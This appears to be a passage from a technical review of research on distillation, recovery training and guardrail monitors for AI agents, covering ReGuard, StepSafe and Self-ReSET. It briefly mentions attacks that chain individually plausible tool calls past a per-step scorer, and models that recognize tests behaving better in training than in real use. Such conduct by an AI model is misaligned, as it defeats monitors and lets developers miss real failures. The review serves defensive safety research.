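Training a student model on two reasonable teachers can make it favor a bad opening. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a student that learns from several teachers, one of which can be the student's own original version. Under reverse KL, the best compromise gives each complete response a probability proportional to the geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities. Suppose a safety teacher gives a good opening a probability of 90% and a bad one 10%, while the original model gives each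 50%. The geometric means are 0.67 and 0.22, so the student would produce the good opening 75% of the time if responses ended after the opening.

Suppose the teachers all continue the bad opening in exactly the same way but differ slightly in how they word what follows the good one, so that each further token multiplies the good opening's weight by 0.99. After 200 tokens, its weight is 0.09, and the student chooses the good opening only 29% of the time, even though no teacher preferred the bad one. The effect disappears with only one teacher if the student can match it exactly.

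### Teachers that act better than they score

*Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (Zhao and Yu, 2026), also from October, found a different problem in agents doing household, shopping and science tasks in simulated environments. Zhao and Yu selected points where an untrained student differed most from its teacher, and let the teacher take over eight times from each. If the student had already gone too far wrong to recover, the teacher should have done no better. In the household tasks, the teacher succeeded 44.2% of the time, compared with 39.9% for the student from the same points. In the science tasks, the rates were 27.5% and 18.6%.

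These success rates are modest, but the teacher could evidently still do something useful from those points. Its token scores did not reflect this. With those scores, the student could keep searching and checking, because each extra check seems reasonable by itself, even though the agent has a limited number of turns. When Zhao and Yu showed the teacher one of its own successful continuations, it gave lower probabilities to the student's hesitating and searching words.

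They then trained a copy of the teacher to give these better-informed scores without seeing the continuation. For a 4-billion-parameter student with a 9-billion-parameter teacher, the success rate rose from 65.8% with ordinary distillation to 81.9% on household tasks, and from 34.6% to 55.9% on shopping tasks. The student also ran out of turns about half as often. The method resembles AggreVaTe, which also learns from runs that the expert finishes.

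The same weakness could matter for safety. In BLINDSPOT, the most successful attacks combined tool calls that each looked plausible, and a teacher that scores one token at a time might approve every call. No experiment has yet tested the repaired scores on harmful tasks.

*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) makes a related argument against using DAgger unchanged for agents. Many actions can be judged right or wrong only later, and a teacher that has to correct every step will sometimes be wrong itself. The paper's method finds the first error in the student's run and restarts training from there, much like Self-ReSET. But DAgger can still work well for agents. Li and colleagues' version outperformed on-policy distillation and other methods on programming tasks. The teacher takes some of the turns during training, so it demonstrates recovery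 as well as scoring it.

### Learning which states can still be made safe

Refusing to act is not always safe for an agent. If a car is heading toward an obstacle, a driving agent that stops giving commands may cause a crash. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) therefore trained ReGuard, a guardrail that can replace a dangerous action with a better one. ReGuard uses an idea from control theory, the study of how to steer physical systems.

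Let ℓ(s) be the distance from failure in state s, with negative values meaning that failure has happened. For a car, this could be the distance to the nearest obstacle, and for a shopping agent, the money left in the budget. The value of a state is

V(s) = max over policies of ( min over all future times t of ℓ(sₜ) ).

V measures the closest the agent will come to failure if it does everything it can to avoid it. If V is zero or more, some sequence of actions still keeps the agent safe. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable, even if it hasn't happened yet. In practice, the guardrail has to estimate V from a text description of the situation.

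Suppose a shopping cart contains five items at $11 and fifteen at $3, for a total of $100. The budget is $50, and the agent can remove only five items before checkout. Removing the five expensive items brings the total to $45. If the agent removes a $3 item first, the total moves closer to the budget, to $97, but the four remaining removals can't bring it below $53, so V is already negative.

ReGuard is a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that learns these values through reinforcement learning in a simulator. It estimates the value after each action the agent proposes. If the estimate is negative, it replaces the proposed action with the one that has the highest value. The same guardrail can protect different agents without access to their parameters.

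Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with models trained on judgments of one action at a time. In a driving simulation, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs when it did all the driving. A model trained on another language model's judgment of each action succeeded in only 44.4%. When the judgments came instead from a nearly ideal controller with access to the exact state of the simulation, the success rate was 81.9%. Judging single actions can therefore work well, but only if the judgments account for where each action will lead.

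They also tested a monitor trained to predict only whether the next action would cause an immediate failure, and to stop the run if so. It had the fewest crashes but did not help the agent reach the goal more often. Adding a good recovery policy barely helped, because the monitor often raised the alarm too late for recovery.

ReGuard overestimated how often it could recover, recognizing as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which its recovery policy went on to fail. In the shopping test, it kept seven of eight carts within budget, the same as GPT-4o without special training, but eight carts are too few to compare them. The method also needs a simulator that reliably shows what each action leads to, and a measure of failure that developers specify in advance. A budget is easy to simulate, but the effect of a leaked document on a company is much harder.

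*StepSafe* (2026) reduces the need for a simulator by training a monitor on recorded agent runs. The monitor sees one action at a time, along with everything before it, and its reward depends on when it intervenes. A run ends in failure if the monitor hasn't intervened on an unsafe action by the last step at which doing so could have prevented the harm. But a recording can't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, so it's easier to use recordings to teach a monitor when to intervene than to teach an agent how to recover.

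### Rare failures and larger models

Training on a model's own mistakes works only if the model makes them during training. Self-ReSET goes through its 1,500 harmful requests three times and samples 16 responses per request each time, which produces 72,000 traces. A failure that happens once in 100,000 responses has about an even chance of never appearing among them. In a service that receives ten million similar requests, it would occur about 100 times, and an attacker who finds a prompt that causes it could repeat it at will.

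The problem gets worse as training succeeds, because the buffer runs out of failures even though the model can still produce rare ones. Developers could sample many more responses or use jailbreak prompts that make failures more common. They could also add openings written in advance, which reach states that the model rarely reaches on its own. Using both prepared openings and the model's own failures therefore seems better than using either alone, but Zhang and colleagues did not test a mixture.

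None of these studies trained a frontier model. The Self-ReSET models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the largest model in the safety distillation experiments had 32 billion. Qwen3-8B recovered more easily than the two older models, and larger models may recover more easily too, but their failures are probably rarer and harder for a guard to detect. Models that recognize tests could also behave better in training than in real use, so the most important failures would never reach the buffer.
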